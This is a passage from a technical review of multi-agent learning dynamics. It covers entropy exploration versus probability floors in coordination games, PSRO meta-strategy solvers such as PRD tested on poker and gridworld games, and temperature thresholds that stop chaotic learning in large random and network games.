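The base points $X_0$ and $Y_0$ are usually the levels at which $G$ and $F$ change sign. A player below its base point contributes a negative amount to $E$. Play converges to the target if $E$ is positive, which can happen even with one player below its base point if the other is far enough above its own.

In the A/B game, the base points correspond to a probability of one third. From (0.1, 0.7), the row player contributes −0.60 to $E$ and the column player contributes +0.86, so $E$ is positive and play reaches A. From (0.1, 0.6), the column player contributes only +0.43, so $E$ is negative and play reaches B. Hirota proves that the test is exact in every coordination game with two strategies per player, meaning that the set where $E$ is positive is the whole basin.

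With more strategies, a positive $E$ still guarantees convergence, but a negative one says nothing. Hirota drew 100 random games of each size, chose a strict pure equilibrium in each as the target, and tried 2,000 starting points per game:

| Strategies per player | Starts that reached the target | Starts the test certified |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.3% | 92.3% |
| 3 | 83.2% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 68.1% | 7.2% |
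| 5 | 55.9% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 56.9% | 0.1% |

Trying 16 variants of the test on each start raised the figure to 14 percent for four strategies and 0.7 percent for six. The test is therefore of little use for forecasting the outcome from the first step when there are more than three or four strategies. It is more useful as a stopping rule, because every path that converges to the target eventually enters the certified region. With four to six strategies, the median time to certify the outcome using all 16 variants was about 40 percent of the median time using a simpler test.

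Hirota extends the result to exponential weights with small enough steps. The theorem concerns the replicator equation without exploration and does not cover learners who see only the payoff of the strategy they played.

### Two kinds of exploration, two thresholds

This subsection compares entropy exploration with a floor, using an original calculation of how much exploration removes the B outcome from the A/B game.

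Under entropy exploration, a rest point with equal probabilities satisfies

$$\log\frac{x}{1-x} = \frac{3x-1}{T}.$$

If both players have the same temperature, they use the same mixed strategy at every rest point in this game. At low temperatures the equation has three solutions, one near each Nash equilibrium. The middle solution is unstable. When both players start with the same strategy, it separates the starting points that lead to B from those that lead to A.

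| Temperature | Probability of A at the B outcome | Dividing line | Probability of A at the A outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.333 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.306 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.007 | 0.265 | above 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.062 | 0.185 | 0.999 |
| 0.33 | no such outcome | none | 0.998 |

As the temperature rises, the B outcome and the dividing line move towards each other until they meet and disappear. Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, show that they meet when the two sides of the equation touch without crossing, which requires equal slopes. Here, the slopes are equal when $1/[x(1-x)] = 3/T$. Solving this together with the original equation gives $x \approx 0.122$ and $T \approx 0.32$. The solution is numerical because, as *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) notes, the critical temperature generally has no closed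 form. Above this temperature, play from every interior start reaches the A outcome.

A floor on action probabilities, by contrast, removes the B outcome only if it exceeds one third. At that outcome both players play A with the floor probability $\varepsilon$, so A earns $2\varepsilon$ and B earns $1-\varepsilon$, which is higher as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one third. PRD's floor is $\gamma/2$, so $\gamma$ would have to exceed two thirds to remove the outcome. A smaller floor leaves the boundary of B's basin unchanged among the starting points it permits, because play reaches the floor only after its direction is settled.

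The same limit applies to learners who usually choose the strategy with the higher estimated payoff and otherwise pick at random. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) derives the conditions under which both outcomes are stable for such learners. With the payoffs above, B remains stable until the minimum probability of each strategy reaches one third.

The thresholds differ so much because entropy exploration responds to payoffs. When one player tries A more often, the other loses less by playing A and so tries it more often too. At a temperature just above 0.32, this feedback moves both players away from B, although each plays A only 12 percent of the time when the outcome near B disappears. A floor fixes the amount of experimentation in advance, so this feedback cannot start.

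Entropy exploration also removes B with a much smaller loss of payoff than a floor does. Just above the critical temperature, the players earn about 1.99 each at the A outcome. With a floor of one third, they can play A at most two thirds of the time and earn exactly 1, no more than at the pure B equilibrium. They would benefit from moving to A only after lowering the floor again.

NashConv can't be used to detect that players have settled on the worse equilibrium. It is zero at both pure equilibria. With a probability floor of 0.05, it is 0.085 at the B outcome and 0.185 at the A outcome, so it is lower at B even though B is the worse outcome.

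### Raising exploration and lowering it again

Once a high temperature has moved the players to A, lowering it does not return them to B. B becomes a possible outcome again, but the players are now in the basin of attraction of A. The result therefore depends on the path of temperatures, not just the final one.

The high temperature has to last until both players' probability of playing A passes one third. If exploration stops abruptly before then, they return to B. When both players start with a probability of 0.01, reaching one third takes about 8 units of time at a temperature of 0.5 and about 60 at 0.33, because play slows down where the B outcome used to be.

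Leonardos and Piliouras show that in games like this one, exploration by a single player is enough. If only the row player explores in the A/B game, then once the temperature exceeds about 1.44, the row player chooses A more than a third of the time even against an opponent who always plays B, and the opponent's best response becomes A.

The equilibrium that survives strong exploration is the risk-dominant one. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026) define the risk-dominant equilibrium as the one with the larger product of the losses each player would incur by deviating alone. In a symmetric game, its strategy is the better reply to an opponent who plays each strategy with probability one half. A payoff-dominant equilibrium gives both players more than the other equilibrium. In the example, A is both,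 so exploration helps. In the Stag Hunt with payoffs of 3 and 1.5, hare is risk-dominant, and a temperature above about 0.36 moves the players from stag to hare. When exploration ends, they earn half of what they earned before.

Leonardos and Piliouras prove that neither the gain nor the loss has a limit. Their two constructions differ in a single payoff. With their free parameter set to 10, each player's payoffs from strategies P and Q are:

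| | Against P | Against Q |
|---|---|---|
| **P** | 20 | 0 in one game, 1.5 in the other |
| **Q** | 19 | 2 |

When P earns 0 against Q, the replicator equation is the same as in the A/B game with Q in place of A, because it depends only on payoff differences within each column. Players who start near P and explore very little end up with 20 each. If they raise the temperature above 0.32 for long enough and then lower it to zero, they end up with 2 each. When P earns 1.5 against Q, the same policy moves players from 2 each to 20 each, and a temperature of about 0.16 is enough. Replacing 20 and 19 with larger numbers that differ by one makes the ratio between the two equilibrium payoffs arbitrarily large without changing either threshold. So neither convergence to a Nash equilibrium nor exploration that moves players from one equilibrium to another guarantees that they reach a good one.

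The prediction is less clear when the players prefer different equilibria. In Leonardos and Piliouras's version of Battle of the Sexes, the players earn 1.5 and 1 in one equilibrium and 1 and 2 in the other. Leonardos and Piliouras tested two exploration schedules, one that starts high and falls to zero, and one that starts low, rises and falls again. With the first player's schedule held fixed, the equilibrium reached depended on the second player's schedule. Kianercy and Galstyan describe another exception, in which neither equilibrium is risk-dominant. If matching on B also paid 2 in the A/B game, the two outcomes would merge once the temperature reached 1, with both players choosing A and B equally often. As the temperature fell again, a slight imbalance would determine which outcome the players reached.

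In larger games, strong exploration can remove the influence of the starting point without leading to the best equilibrium. Leonardos and Piliouras tested entropy exploration in a potential game with ten strategies per player and a highest potential of 10, starting runs near each of the 100 pure strategy combinations. When both players explored strongly, every run ended at the best combination. When the second player explored less, every run ended at a potential of about 9.56, including those that started next to the best combination.

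Other features of learning can change which equilibrium players select. Mohammadi and colleagues study populations in which one member at a time revises its strategy, usually to a best response and occasionally by mistake. As mistakes become rare, a population that cares only about expected payoffs spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Sufficiently risk-seeking members instead favour the payoff-dominant equilibrium (stag in the Stag Hunt), and sufficiently risk-averse members favour the equilibrium whose strategy has the highest minimum payoff (hare). In the A/B game, both strategies have a minimum payoff of 0, and the population selects A whatever its attitude to risk.

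Geng and colleagues studied a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation keeps the environment prosperous and defection degrades it. An intermediate amount of entropy exploration weakened strong habits of defection enough to preserve the prosperous state. If the players cared enough about the future, the defecting outcome disappeared and play reached cooperation from every starting point.

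## Poker and gridworld games: the method inside a training algorithm

In the games so far, the players had the full payoff table from the start. Poker has too many strategies for a full table, because each strategy has to specify an action for every situation a player might face. PSRO works with a small table that grows during training, and Lanctot and colleagues designed PRD to pick a mixture of the policies in it. New policies train against this mixture, and it can serve as the player's final strategy, but a mixture that is good for one purpose can be poor for the other.

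### The training loop

A policy is a complete way of playing the game, usually a neural network, and each policy counts as one strategy in the table. PSRO repeats a short loop:

1. Each player starts with one policy, typically one that moves at random.
2. The algorithm simulates games between all combinations of policies and records the average payoffs.
3. The meta-strategy solver computes a mixture for each player from this table.
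4. Each player trains a new policy by reinforcement learning against opponents drawn from the other players' mixtures.
5. The new policies join the pool, and the loop returns to step 2.

The opponents stay fixed during step 4, so each player faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem.

Suppose both players of Rock-Paper-Scissors start with only Rock. The best response is Paper, so Paper joins the pool. A solver that computes the Nash equilibrium of the table now puts all the weight on Paper, so the next policy is Scissors. With all three in the pool, the solver returns one third each, and no new policy can beat that mix. A solver that always puts all the weight on the newest policy would add Rock again, then Paper, and so on forever.

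With certain solvers, PSRO becomes an older algorithm. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives iterated best response, equal weights give a form of fictitious play, and the Nash equilibrium of the table gives double oracle. Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in finite two-player zero-sum games, but it may have to add every strategy first, as it does in Rock-Paper-Scissors.

With $n$ players and $K$ policies each, the table has $K^n$ cells, or 125,000 for three players with 50 policies each. To avoid building such a large table, Lanctot and colleagues also developed a sample-based variant, deep cognitive hierarchies (DCH). It has a fixed number of levels, and all policies train in parallel. Level 0 plays randomly, and each higher level trains against a mixture of policies from its own and lower levels. The solvers don't use a payoff table. Sample-based PRD instead estimates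 each policy's value from its 10 latest payoffs and the player's average from the 50 latest.

### Leduc poker in 2017

Leduc poker uses six cards. Each player holds one private card, and a public card appears between the two rounds of betting. Lanctot and colleagues used this game to compare sample-based PRD with sample-based regret matching and Exp3, the sample-based form of Hedge.

In the two-player game, PRD gave the lowest NashConv, followed by regret matching and then Exp3. The best exploration rate for NashConv was $\gamma = 0.4$. When the aim was to win as much as possible from fixed opponents, $\gamma = 0.1$ worked best and the choice of solver hardly mattered.

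The paper's appendix reports a linear regression on all the final runs. The table gives its estimates of these effects as changes in NashConv, measured in chips.

| Change in settings | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.25 | −0.33 | −0.44 |
| $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.48 | −0.66 |
| Exp3 to PRD | −0.40 | −0.95 |
| Exp3 to regret matching | −0.34 | −0.96 |

PRD's lead over regret matching was small with two players and disappeared with three. More exploration helped in both games, and with two players it mattered much more than the choice between PRD and regret matching. The regression assumes that the effect of each setting doesn't depend on the others, which may not be true.

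It is hard to tell why a high $\gamma$ helped, because it has two effects. It keeps older policies in the training mixture, as the designers intended, but it also gives the solver more frequent payoff samples for rarely played policies. With ten policies, $\gamma = 0.4$ means each is played with probability at least 0.04, so even the rarest gets ten new payoffs in about 250 samples. At $\gamma = 0.1$ this takes about 1,000 samples, during which the other policies keep changing. A solver with an exact payoff table does not depend on these samples, so the best $\gamma$ for DCH may not be the best for PSRO.

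It is also unclear whether the ranking tests PRD's projection. Lanctot and colleagues write that their sample-based solvers mix in a share $\gamma$ of uniform play. If PRD does this too, the experiment compared three update rules with the same kind of exploration.

Lanctot and colleagues also compared PSRO and DCH with neural fictitious self-play, which trains one network to respond to opponents and another to imitate the player's average past behavior. PSRO and DCH reduced NashConv faster at first but then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play reached a lower final value. They suggest that neural fictitious self-play learns more accurate probabilities for situations late in a hand, whereas PSRO and DCH only mix whole policies.

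Against fixed opponents, the order was reversed. PSRO and DCH won more, presumably because training against a varied mixture of opponents had taught their policies to recognise and exploit weak play. The fixed opponents included a random player and a near-equilibrium strategy computed by counterfactual regret minimization, a standard poker algorithm. That strategy had a NashConv of 0.064 in the two-player game.

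### Laser tag with unfamiliar partners

The second set of experiments measured how much agents overfit to the partners they trained with. In laser tag, two agents move around a small grid and see only part of it. An agent scores a point by hitting the other agent twice with a beam, which sends that agent back to a starting position.

Lanctot and colleagues trained several pairs of agents with identical settings but different random seeds. They then had agents from different pairs play each other and measured how much the total reward fell. For independent learners on the smallest map, the average total was 30.44 when agents played with their original partner and 20.03 when they played with one from another pair, a drop of 34.2 percent.

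| Map | Independent learners | DCH, full mixture | DCH, top policy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% | 14.7% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% | 27.0% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% | 11.8% |

DCH removed most of the loss, but PRD may not have been responsible. Lanctot and colleagues do not name the solver they used here or compare solvers on this task. Any method that trains against a varied set of opponents might have had a similar effect. A run with equal weights on all policies would have distinguished between the two explanations.

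The last column compares training against a mixture with playing one. The top policy trained against the mixture but plays alone, and it still loses far less than an independent learner, so much of the benefit comes from training. Playing the full mixture helped further on the first two maps, but on small4 the top policy alone did slightly better. Adding levels brought diminishing returns. On small4, the loss was 24.6 percent with three levels, 15.6 percent with five and 15.0 percent with ten.

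In two other gridworld games, independent learners had almost no trouble with strangers, and DCH lowered their rewards. In one, where both agents score when both reach their destinations, total reward with a stranger fell from 106.3 to 91.5. Training against many kinds of partner can therefore lower rewards when the partner's habits matter little.

### Poker with up to five players

Two years later, Muller and colleagues compared PRD with other solvers. They computed best responses exactly instead of training networks, and estimated each entry in the payoff table from 100 simulated games. They used Leduc poker with two and three players, and Kuhn poker with two to five players. Kuhn poker is a smaller game with one card per player and a single round of betting.

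In two-player Kuhn poker, PRD, α-Rank and an exact Nash solver all brought NashConv towards zero at about the same rate. Weighting policies equally was slower, which Muller and colleagues attribute to training against policies that play badly. Computing an exact equilibrium was impractical with more than two players, but PRD and α-Rank still performed comparably in Kuhn poker.

In three-player Leduc poker, α-Rank reduced NashConv fastest. Equal weights stayed close behind for most of the training, and PRD took much longer to reach a similar level. Because α-Rank does not aim at a Nash equilibrium, this result is early evidence that a training mixture can work well without approximating one.

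A solver called rectified Nash failed in two-player Kuhn poker. It trains each player only against policies that the player already beats. The first player could beat only the opponent's random starting policy, so it kept producing the same response. The second player soon had no new policies to respond to, and the two pools together held five distinct policies, including the two random starting policies. Rectified Nash was designed for symmetric games, but the players in Kuhn poker have different roles.

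These experiments provide little evidence about forced exploration because, with $\gamma = 10^{-10}$ and runs lasting 50 units of time, the floor affects only policies that trail the average payoff by about 0.46 throughout. With ten policies, a policy at the floor would turn up about once in 100 billion draws, so in practice it never appears in training.

What kept weak policies in the mixture was the time average. The following estimate is original. If a policy trails the average by a constant amount $g$, its probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-gt}$ by time $t$, so its average over the run is its uniform share multiplied by

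$$\frac{1 - e^{-50g}}{50g}.$$

For a deficit of 0.5 this factor is 0.04, so one policy among ten would keep an average probability of 0.004, or 400 million times the floor. The length of the run therefore determined the amount of exploration, and a longer run would have reduced it.

### Stopping early instead of setting a floor

Wang and Wellman (2023), in *Regularization for Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, use this side effect deliberately. Their solver, regularized replicator dynamics (RRD), starts from equal weights and follows the replicator equation until NashConv in the payoff table falls to a chosen threshold. Stopping there leaves some weight on policies that a longer run would have eliminated.

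In two-player Leduc poker, RRD reduced NashConv in the full game much faster than PRD, double oracle and fictitious play. Stopping RRD at a target level of NashConv worked better than stopping after a fixed number of steps, because different payoff tables need different numbers of steps to reach the same level. The best target was 0.35 chips. Every target tested across a wide range beat double oracle, but performance worsened when the target was too low or too high.

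Wang and Wellman gave PRD a minimum probability of $10^{-10}$ and let it run for up to 100 units of time, so PRD, like RRD, had practically no forced exploration. The comparison therefore shows that stopping early beats running for a long time, but not how RRD would compare with PRD under the minimum probabilities that worked best in 2017. Wang and Wellman also tried a QRE of the payoff table, the rest point of entropy exploration, and found it promising in the same game, although its results worsened slightly towards the end.

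Early stopping helps because an exact equilibrium of a small payoff table is tuned to the few policies in it, and opponents can exploit it with policies that the table lacks. RRD's mixture is worse than the Nash equilibrium within the table by design, but in the full game it had much lower NashConv than the table's equilibrium throughout training.

Training against the mixture with the lowest NashConv in the full game can be a mistake. Wang and Wellman illustrate this with a symmetric game that has 1,000 strategies, in which the 1,000th is by far the best for both players. The pool contains the first two strategies, $s_1$ and $s_2$, and $s_2$ does better than $s_1$ against both.

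| Training mixture | NashConv in the full game | Best response from outside the pool |
|---|---|---|
| All $s_1$ | 0.022 | $s_{500}$ |
| Half $s_1$, half $s_2$ | 0.149 | $s_{1000}$ |
| All $s_2$ (Nash equilibrium of the table) | 0.200 | $s_3$ |

Double oracle adds $s_3$ next and then adds the remaining strategies almost one by one. Training against $s_1$ adds $s_{500}$, which does not change which mixture is best, so the next round again produces a similar strategy. Training against the half-and-half mixture produces $s_{1000}$ at once.

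### When a floor finds a strategy and when it hides one

The calculations in this subsection are original. In Wang and Wellman's game, $s_3$ earns 0 against $s_1$ and 0.2 against $s_2$, while $s_{1000}$ earns 0.005 and 0.199. If the opponent plays $s_1$ with probability $p$, then $s_{1000}$ is the better response when

$$0.005p + 0.199(1-p) > 0.2(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > \tfrac16.$$

PRD lowers $s_1$ to the floor, which is $\gamma/2$ with two policies in the pool. A $\gamma$ of 0.4 therefore finds the best strategy immediately, and a $\gamma$ of 0.1 does not. The time average used by Muller and colleagues would succeed too, because $s_1$ has an average probability of about 0.19 over 50 units of time. Over 100 units this falls to about 0.09, which is too low. (At $\gamma = 0.4$ the best strategy wins by only 0.0002, so a policy trained by reinforcement learning could easily miss it.)

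A probability floor can also prevent the algorithm from finding a new strategy. Suppose the pool in a symmetric zero-sum game contains a strong policy S and a weak policy W, and S wins 1 from W. A third policy, X, is not yet in the pool but would win 0.05 from either. A Nash solver puts all the weight on S, so the best response is X. With $\gamma = 0.2$, PRD keeps W at a probability of 0.1. Against this mixture S earns 0.1 and X earns 0.05, so the best response is S, which is already in the pool.

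If PSRO stops when it finds nothing new, it never discovers X. Many implementations add the new copy of S anyway, and they eventually find X because each copy lowers the floor, which is $\gamma$ divided by the number of policies. With five policies, W's probability is 0.04, S earns 0.04, and X becomes the best response. By then, the algorithm has trained three useless copies of S.

Wang and Wellman prove that if the best responses to a training mixture are already in the pool, the mixture's NashConv is no higher in the full game than in the payoff table. In the example, each player can gain at most 0.1 by deviating. But a large floor can make this bound too loose to be useful.

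Muller and colleagues found that α-Rank can fail in a similar way. In their five-strategy zero-sum game, one strategy beats each of the others by a small amount. Starting from one of the other four, PSRO with α-Rank adds the remaining three but never the one that beats them all, because large wins against some strategies in the mixture outweigh small wins against all of them. They fixed this by training each new policy to beat as much of the mixture as possible, by any margin.

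### Scoring the pool and scoring the mixture

Many PSRO experiments use the same solver to choose training opponents and to compute the final mixture whose NashConv they report, which makes the results hard to interpret. A pool built with equal weights might contain every policy needed for an equilibrium and still score badly, because the final mixture also gives equal weight to the worst policies. A high floor on each policy's probability has the same disadvantage.

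Wang and Wellman therefore also scored the pools in two-player Leduc with the same solver, following a rule from earlier work by Wang, Ma and Wellman. RRD still improved faster than PRD and double oracle, so its advantage came at least partly from better policies in the pool.

The right solver also depends on the goal. *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* applies PSRO to negotiation, where low NashConv does not guarantee good deals. In a three-player trading game, five of the six solvers with the most efficient outcomes were based on bargaining theory. For a study with human negotiators, the researchers trained more than 100 PSRO agents and selected four by how competitive, cooperative or fair they were. None of the four had trained with PRD; the most cooperative one had used equal weights, and the other three a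 correlated-equilibrium solver.

### Solvers written by a language model

In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues searched automatically for better solvers. They used AlphaEvolve, a system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score well. It could change the training solver and the evaluation solver separately, starting from equal weights for both. They ran the search on four small games, then tested the resulting solvers on 14 others, including variants of poker, Liar's Dice and Battleship.

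PRD was one of the baselines, alongside equal weights, α-Rank, regret matching and, for two players, exact Nash equilibrium. Li and colleagues do not state what floor they used for PRD. All solvers had exact payoffs and exact best responses. They measured exploitability, defined here as NashConv divided by the number of players, after 100 rounds of PSRO.

The search produced a complicated solver, SHOR-PSRO. Its core is a form of regret matching that predicts the next payoffs. The language model had added a bonus for rarely used policies, a bias towards the policies with the highest payoffs, and schedules that reduced both over time. Li and colleagues then removed the parts one at a time and built a much simpler solver, PM-PSRO, from those that mattered. Both ranked in the top three on all 18 games and had the lowest exploitability on 12 of them.

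They also ran the solvers on random constant-sum games with three to five players and 20 to 100 strategies each, drawing 1,000 games for each setting. PRD and the other baselines typically stopped improving before the halfway point, while the two new solvers kept improving and finished ahead in every setting.

Removing parts of SHOR-PSRO had the following typical effects on exploitability in the 14 test games, converted here from the logarithmic scores in the paper:

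| Change to SHOR-PSRO | Exploitability in test games |
|---|---|
| Remove regret matching | 18 times higher |
| Train with the evaluation solver | 3.5 times higher |
| Evaluate with the training solver | 5% lower |
| Remove the bonus for rare policies | 3% lower |
| Keep the exploration settings constant | 4% lower |

The solver did slightly better without the bonus for rare policies, which is the part closest in purpose to PRD's floor. This doesn't rule out a benefit from exploration in general, because the training solver also averages its strategies over time, which keeps some weight on policies it has stopped using.

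The second row is the clearest evidence that a solver suited to evaluation can be unsuited to training. The evaluation solver ran for more steps and explored less, but it returned its last strategies instead of their average over time. Using it for training made the results much worse. If a solver cycles, its last strategies can be far from equilibrium, and new policies would then train against an arbitrary point in the cycle. Li and colleagues concluded that a single solver that returns time averages works better for both training and evaluation.

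### A strong solver that misses the equilibrium

PM-PSRO, where PM stands for projection matching, uses a different projection from PRD. It subtracts the unweighted average payoff of all policies in the pool from each policy's payoff, which is also the first step of the projection dynamic. It adds up these differences over time, plays each policy in proportion to its total if that is positive, and returns the time-averaged strategy. It sets no minimum probability, so a policy can have probability zero. Ordinary regret matching differs only in that it subtracts the player's own average payoff, which gives little weight to policies the player rarely uses.

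That difference can prevent PM-PSRO's solver from finding an equilibrium, as in the earlier game with the useless row C. (This calculation is also original.) If the column player plays L with probability $y$, then A, B and C earn $y$, $1-y$ and $-1$, and their plain average is always zero. A's total is therefore the sum of past values of $y$, and B's is the sum of past values of $1-y$. The row player then plays A with a probability equal to the average of $y$ so far.

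The column player keeps adjusting until A's probability is 0.75, so the average of $y$ must also approach 0.75. In the Nash equilibrium, the value is 0.5. The row player's regret at the averaged strategies is 0.125, even though the row player never plays C. If C were not in the table, the same solver's averages would converge to the equilibrium.

PRD has a related weakness in this game. Keeping C at its minimum probability also shifts the column player's probabilities. In both cases, a strategy that nobody should use affects how the players mix the others. PM-PSRO has no convergence guarantee, yet its strong results on 18 games show that a solver can work well inside PSRO without reliably solving the payoff table it receives.

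## Large random and network games: how much exploration stops cycles and chaos

Matching Pennies, Rock-Paper-Scissors and the A/B coordination game are small games with special structure. To find out how learning behaves in a typical game, researchers draw payoff tables at random, run a learning rule on each one and record whether play settles.

### Two players with fifty strategies each

*Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) studies two-player games with 50 strategies per player. Every payoff is drawn from a normal distribution and stays fixed while the players learn. The paper varies the correlation $\Gamma$ between the two players' payoffs in the same cell of the payoff table. A correlation of −1 makes the game zero-sum, and 0 makes the payoffs independent.

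Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every strategy and updates it by

$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)Q_i + u_i, \qquad x_i \propto e^{\beta Q_i},$$

where $u_i$ is the strategy's expected payoff against the opponent's current mixture. The parameter $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting. Each step changes $\log x_i$ by $\beta u_i - \alpha\log x_i$, plus a term that is the same for all strategies. For small $\beta$ this is entropy exploration with temperature $T = \alpha/\beta$ and step size $\beta$. With $\alpha = 0$ the players forget nothing, do not explore, and follow the replicator equation.

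Play settled when the game was close to zero-sum and players forgot quickly, but ended in cycles or chaos when payoffs were close to independent and memories were long. Motion is chaotic if it stays bounded, never repeats, and separates almost identical starting points exponentially fast. Some of the chaos involved many strategies at once. This was most pronounced when the correlation between the players' payoffs was about −0.6, which Galla and Farmer could not explain. Individual strategies spent long periods at probabilities as low as $10^{-72}$ and then suddenly became common.

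### More players

Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the experiment to games with two to five players. Because the payoff table grows so fast with the number of players, they had to cut the number of strategies per player from 50 in two-player games to 4 in five-player games. For each setting, they started play from 500 random points.

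They ran the rule for up to 500,000 steps. If every probability varied by less than 1 percent over 10,000 steps, they recorded a rest point. If play kept returning to within 0.1 percent of an earlier profile, they recorded a cycle. They classed everything else as chaos, though that category could also include very slow cycles or cycles that keep lengthening, as in bad Rock-Paper-Scissors. They separately measured how fast nearby starting points diverge and concluded that most of these runs were chaotic. Some runs looked chaotic for a long time before collapsing to a rest point, so a shorter experiment would have misclassified them.

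At high temperatures, play reached the same rest point from every start. Below a threshold, the outcome depended on the correlation. Competing players mostly ended in chaos, and players with aligned interests ended at one of several rest points. To locate the threshold for large games, Sanders and colleagues used a method from statistical physics that averages over all payoff tables as the number of strategies grows. For $p$ players with independent payoffs it is

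$$T_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{e(p-1)}.$$

The prediction matched the simulations well for two players with 50 strategies. For five players with only four strategies each it was too high.

In two-player zero-sum games such as Matching Pennies, any positive temperature is enough for learning to converge. With three or more players, learning in random zero-sum games can be chaotic over a range of positive temperatures. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem of Leonardos and colleagues for zero-sum networks, because that theorem requires each player's payoff to be a sum of payoffs from two-player games. Without that structure, the zero-sum condition restricts a game very little, because any game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who absorbs everyone else's gains and losses.

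In the formula, Sanders and colleagues measure temperature relative to the payoff differences that a player faces against opponents who mix evenly. If each of the $p$ players has $N$ strategies, a strategy's expected payoff is an average over $N^{p-1}$ outcomes, so these differences shrink as the number of players grows. The last column of the table is this report's own conversion to ordinary payoff units, for payoffs with a standard deviation of 1.

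| Players | Threshold relative to payoff differences | Threshold in payoff units, 12 strategies each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 2.86 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 3.30 | 0.02 |

The finding that more players need more exploration holds only when exploration is measured relative to the incentives they face. If the spread of payoffs in the table stays the same, the threshold temperature falls as players are added.

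### Large coordination games

Sanders and colleagues could calculate the threshold only for competing or independent players. Chan, de Keijzer and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotic Extinction in Large Coordination Games*, extended the method to players whose payoffs are positively correlated. With many players, the threshold approaches

$$T_{\text{crit}} = (1 + c)\sqrt{e(p-1)},$$

where $c$ is the correlation between any two players' payoffs. Players with identical payoffs therefore need about twice the temperature of players in a large zero-sum game. They checked the formula's predecessor, which covers any number of players, on 40 random games per setting with 100 starts each, and the simulations broadly agreed.

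Aligned interests raise the threshold because "unstable" here means that the outcome depends on the starting point, as in the A/B game. Play still converges below the threshold. At temperatures above it, play reaches the same outcome from every starting point, but that outcome isn't necessarily good. Chan and colleagues leave open which temperature is best.

Entropy exploration gives every strategy a positive probability, but in large coordination games a small share of strategies almost disappears, because their probabilities shrink faster than $1/N$ as the number of strategies $N$ grows. This share is predicted to be between 0.01 and 1 percent near the threshold and to fall quickly above it. Simulations show such a group forming but are too small to confirm its size. PRD prevents this because its floor $\gamma/N$ is always the same fraction of the uniform probability $1/N$.

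### A temperature that guarantees convergence

The random-game thresholds describe typical games. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, proved bounds that hold for every network game, in which each player adds up its payoffs from two-player games with its neighbours. For each pair of neighbours, add the two players' payoffs in every cell, and let $\sigma$ be the most that any of the resulting tables can stretch a vector. In a zero-sum pair the sums are all zero, so $\sigma$ measures how far the players' interests coincide. Entropy exploration reaches a single QRE from every interior start if every player's temperature exceeds

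$$\tfrac12\,\sigma \times (\text{the largest number of neighbours of any player}).$$

The proof compares two effects. Let $d_k$ be the difference between two possible mixed strategies of player $k$, let $A^{kl}$ be its payoffs against neighbour $l$, and let $G$ be the table with a 1 for each pair of neighbours and 0 elsewhere. Summing over the pairs,

$$\sum_{(k,l)} d_k^\top\big(A^{kl} + (A^{lk})^\top\big)d_l \;\le\; \tfrac12\,\sigma\,\lVert G\rVert_2 \sum_k \lVert d_k\rVert^2.$$

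The left side measures how strongly payoffs can reinforce a joint change of strategy, and entropy opposes that change by at least $T\sum_k \lVert d_k\rVert^2$. If $T$ exceeds $\frac12\sigma\lVert G\rVert_2$, the game with the entropy term is strictly stable in the sense defined for the projection dynamic, so it has one rest point and play converges to it.

The factor $\lVert G\rVert_2$, the most $G$ can stretch a vector, never exceeds the largest number of neighbours any player has and can be much smaller. Hussain and colleagues state this sharper bound only for networks in which every pair plays the same game, but the inequality above holds without that restriction.

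For 15 players with $\sigma = 2$, the sharper bound is 2 on a ring, 3.7 on a star (where everyone plays only with a central player) and 14 in a fully connected network (where everyone plays with everyone). The ring's bound stays at 2 however many players join. In simulations of two three-strategy games, the temperature needed followed the same pattern. It did not change with the number of players on a ring, grew in proportion to that number in a fully connected network, and grew more slowly on a star. The temperature needed was far lower in the game that was nearly zero-sum.

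Part of this difference comes from payoff size, because a player with 14 neighbours adds up 14 payoffs. If players received the average instead, the bound would be $\frac12\sigma$ for both the ring and the fully connected network.

The bounds are sufficient but often much higher than necessary. In the A/B game, the combined payoffs are 4 and 2 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so $\sigma = 4$ and the bound is a temperature of 2. The outcome near B disappears at about 0.32, less than a sixth of the bound.

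### What the guarantee costs

A higher temperature also moves the QRE away from Nash equilibrium. Hussain and colleagues replaced the earlier upper bound on this error with an exact expression. At a QRE, each strategy's log probability equals its payoff divided by $T$, plus a constant, so a player's regret is

$$T\Big(\max_i \log x_i - \sum_i x_i\log x_i\Big).$$

It is zero if the player mixes evenly. Maximising the bracket bounds regret at $0.28T$ with two strategies and $2.13T$ with 50, compared with $0.69T$ and $3.91T$ under the earlier bound.

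In the A/B game at the guaranteed temperature of 2, both players choose A with probability 0.60, earn 0.88 each and have a regret of 0.32. They would do better at the inferior equilibrium, where both earn 1. At a temperature just above the true threshold, they earn 1.99 each.

In a large game, even exploration at the true threshold for stopping cycles and chaos can give up more than half of the gain over uniform play that a best response would bring. This is an original estimate based on the solution that Sanders and colleagues found for many strategies. With two players and independent payoffs, the log probabilities at the threshold follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. For 50 strategies and payoffs with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold temperature is 0.23. At that temperature, a best response earns about 0.52 more than uniform play, but the player's own mixture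 earns only about 0.23 more.

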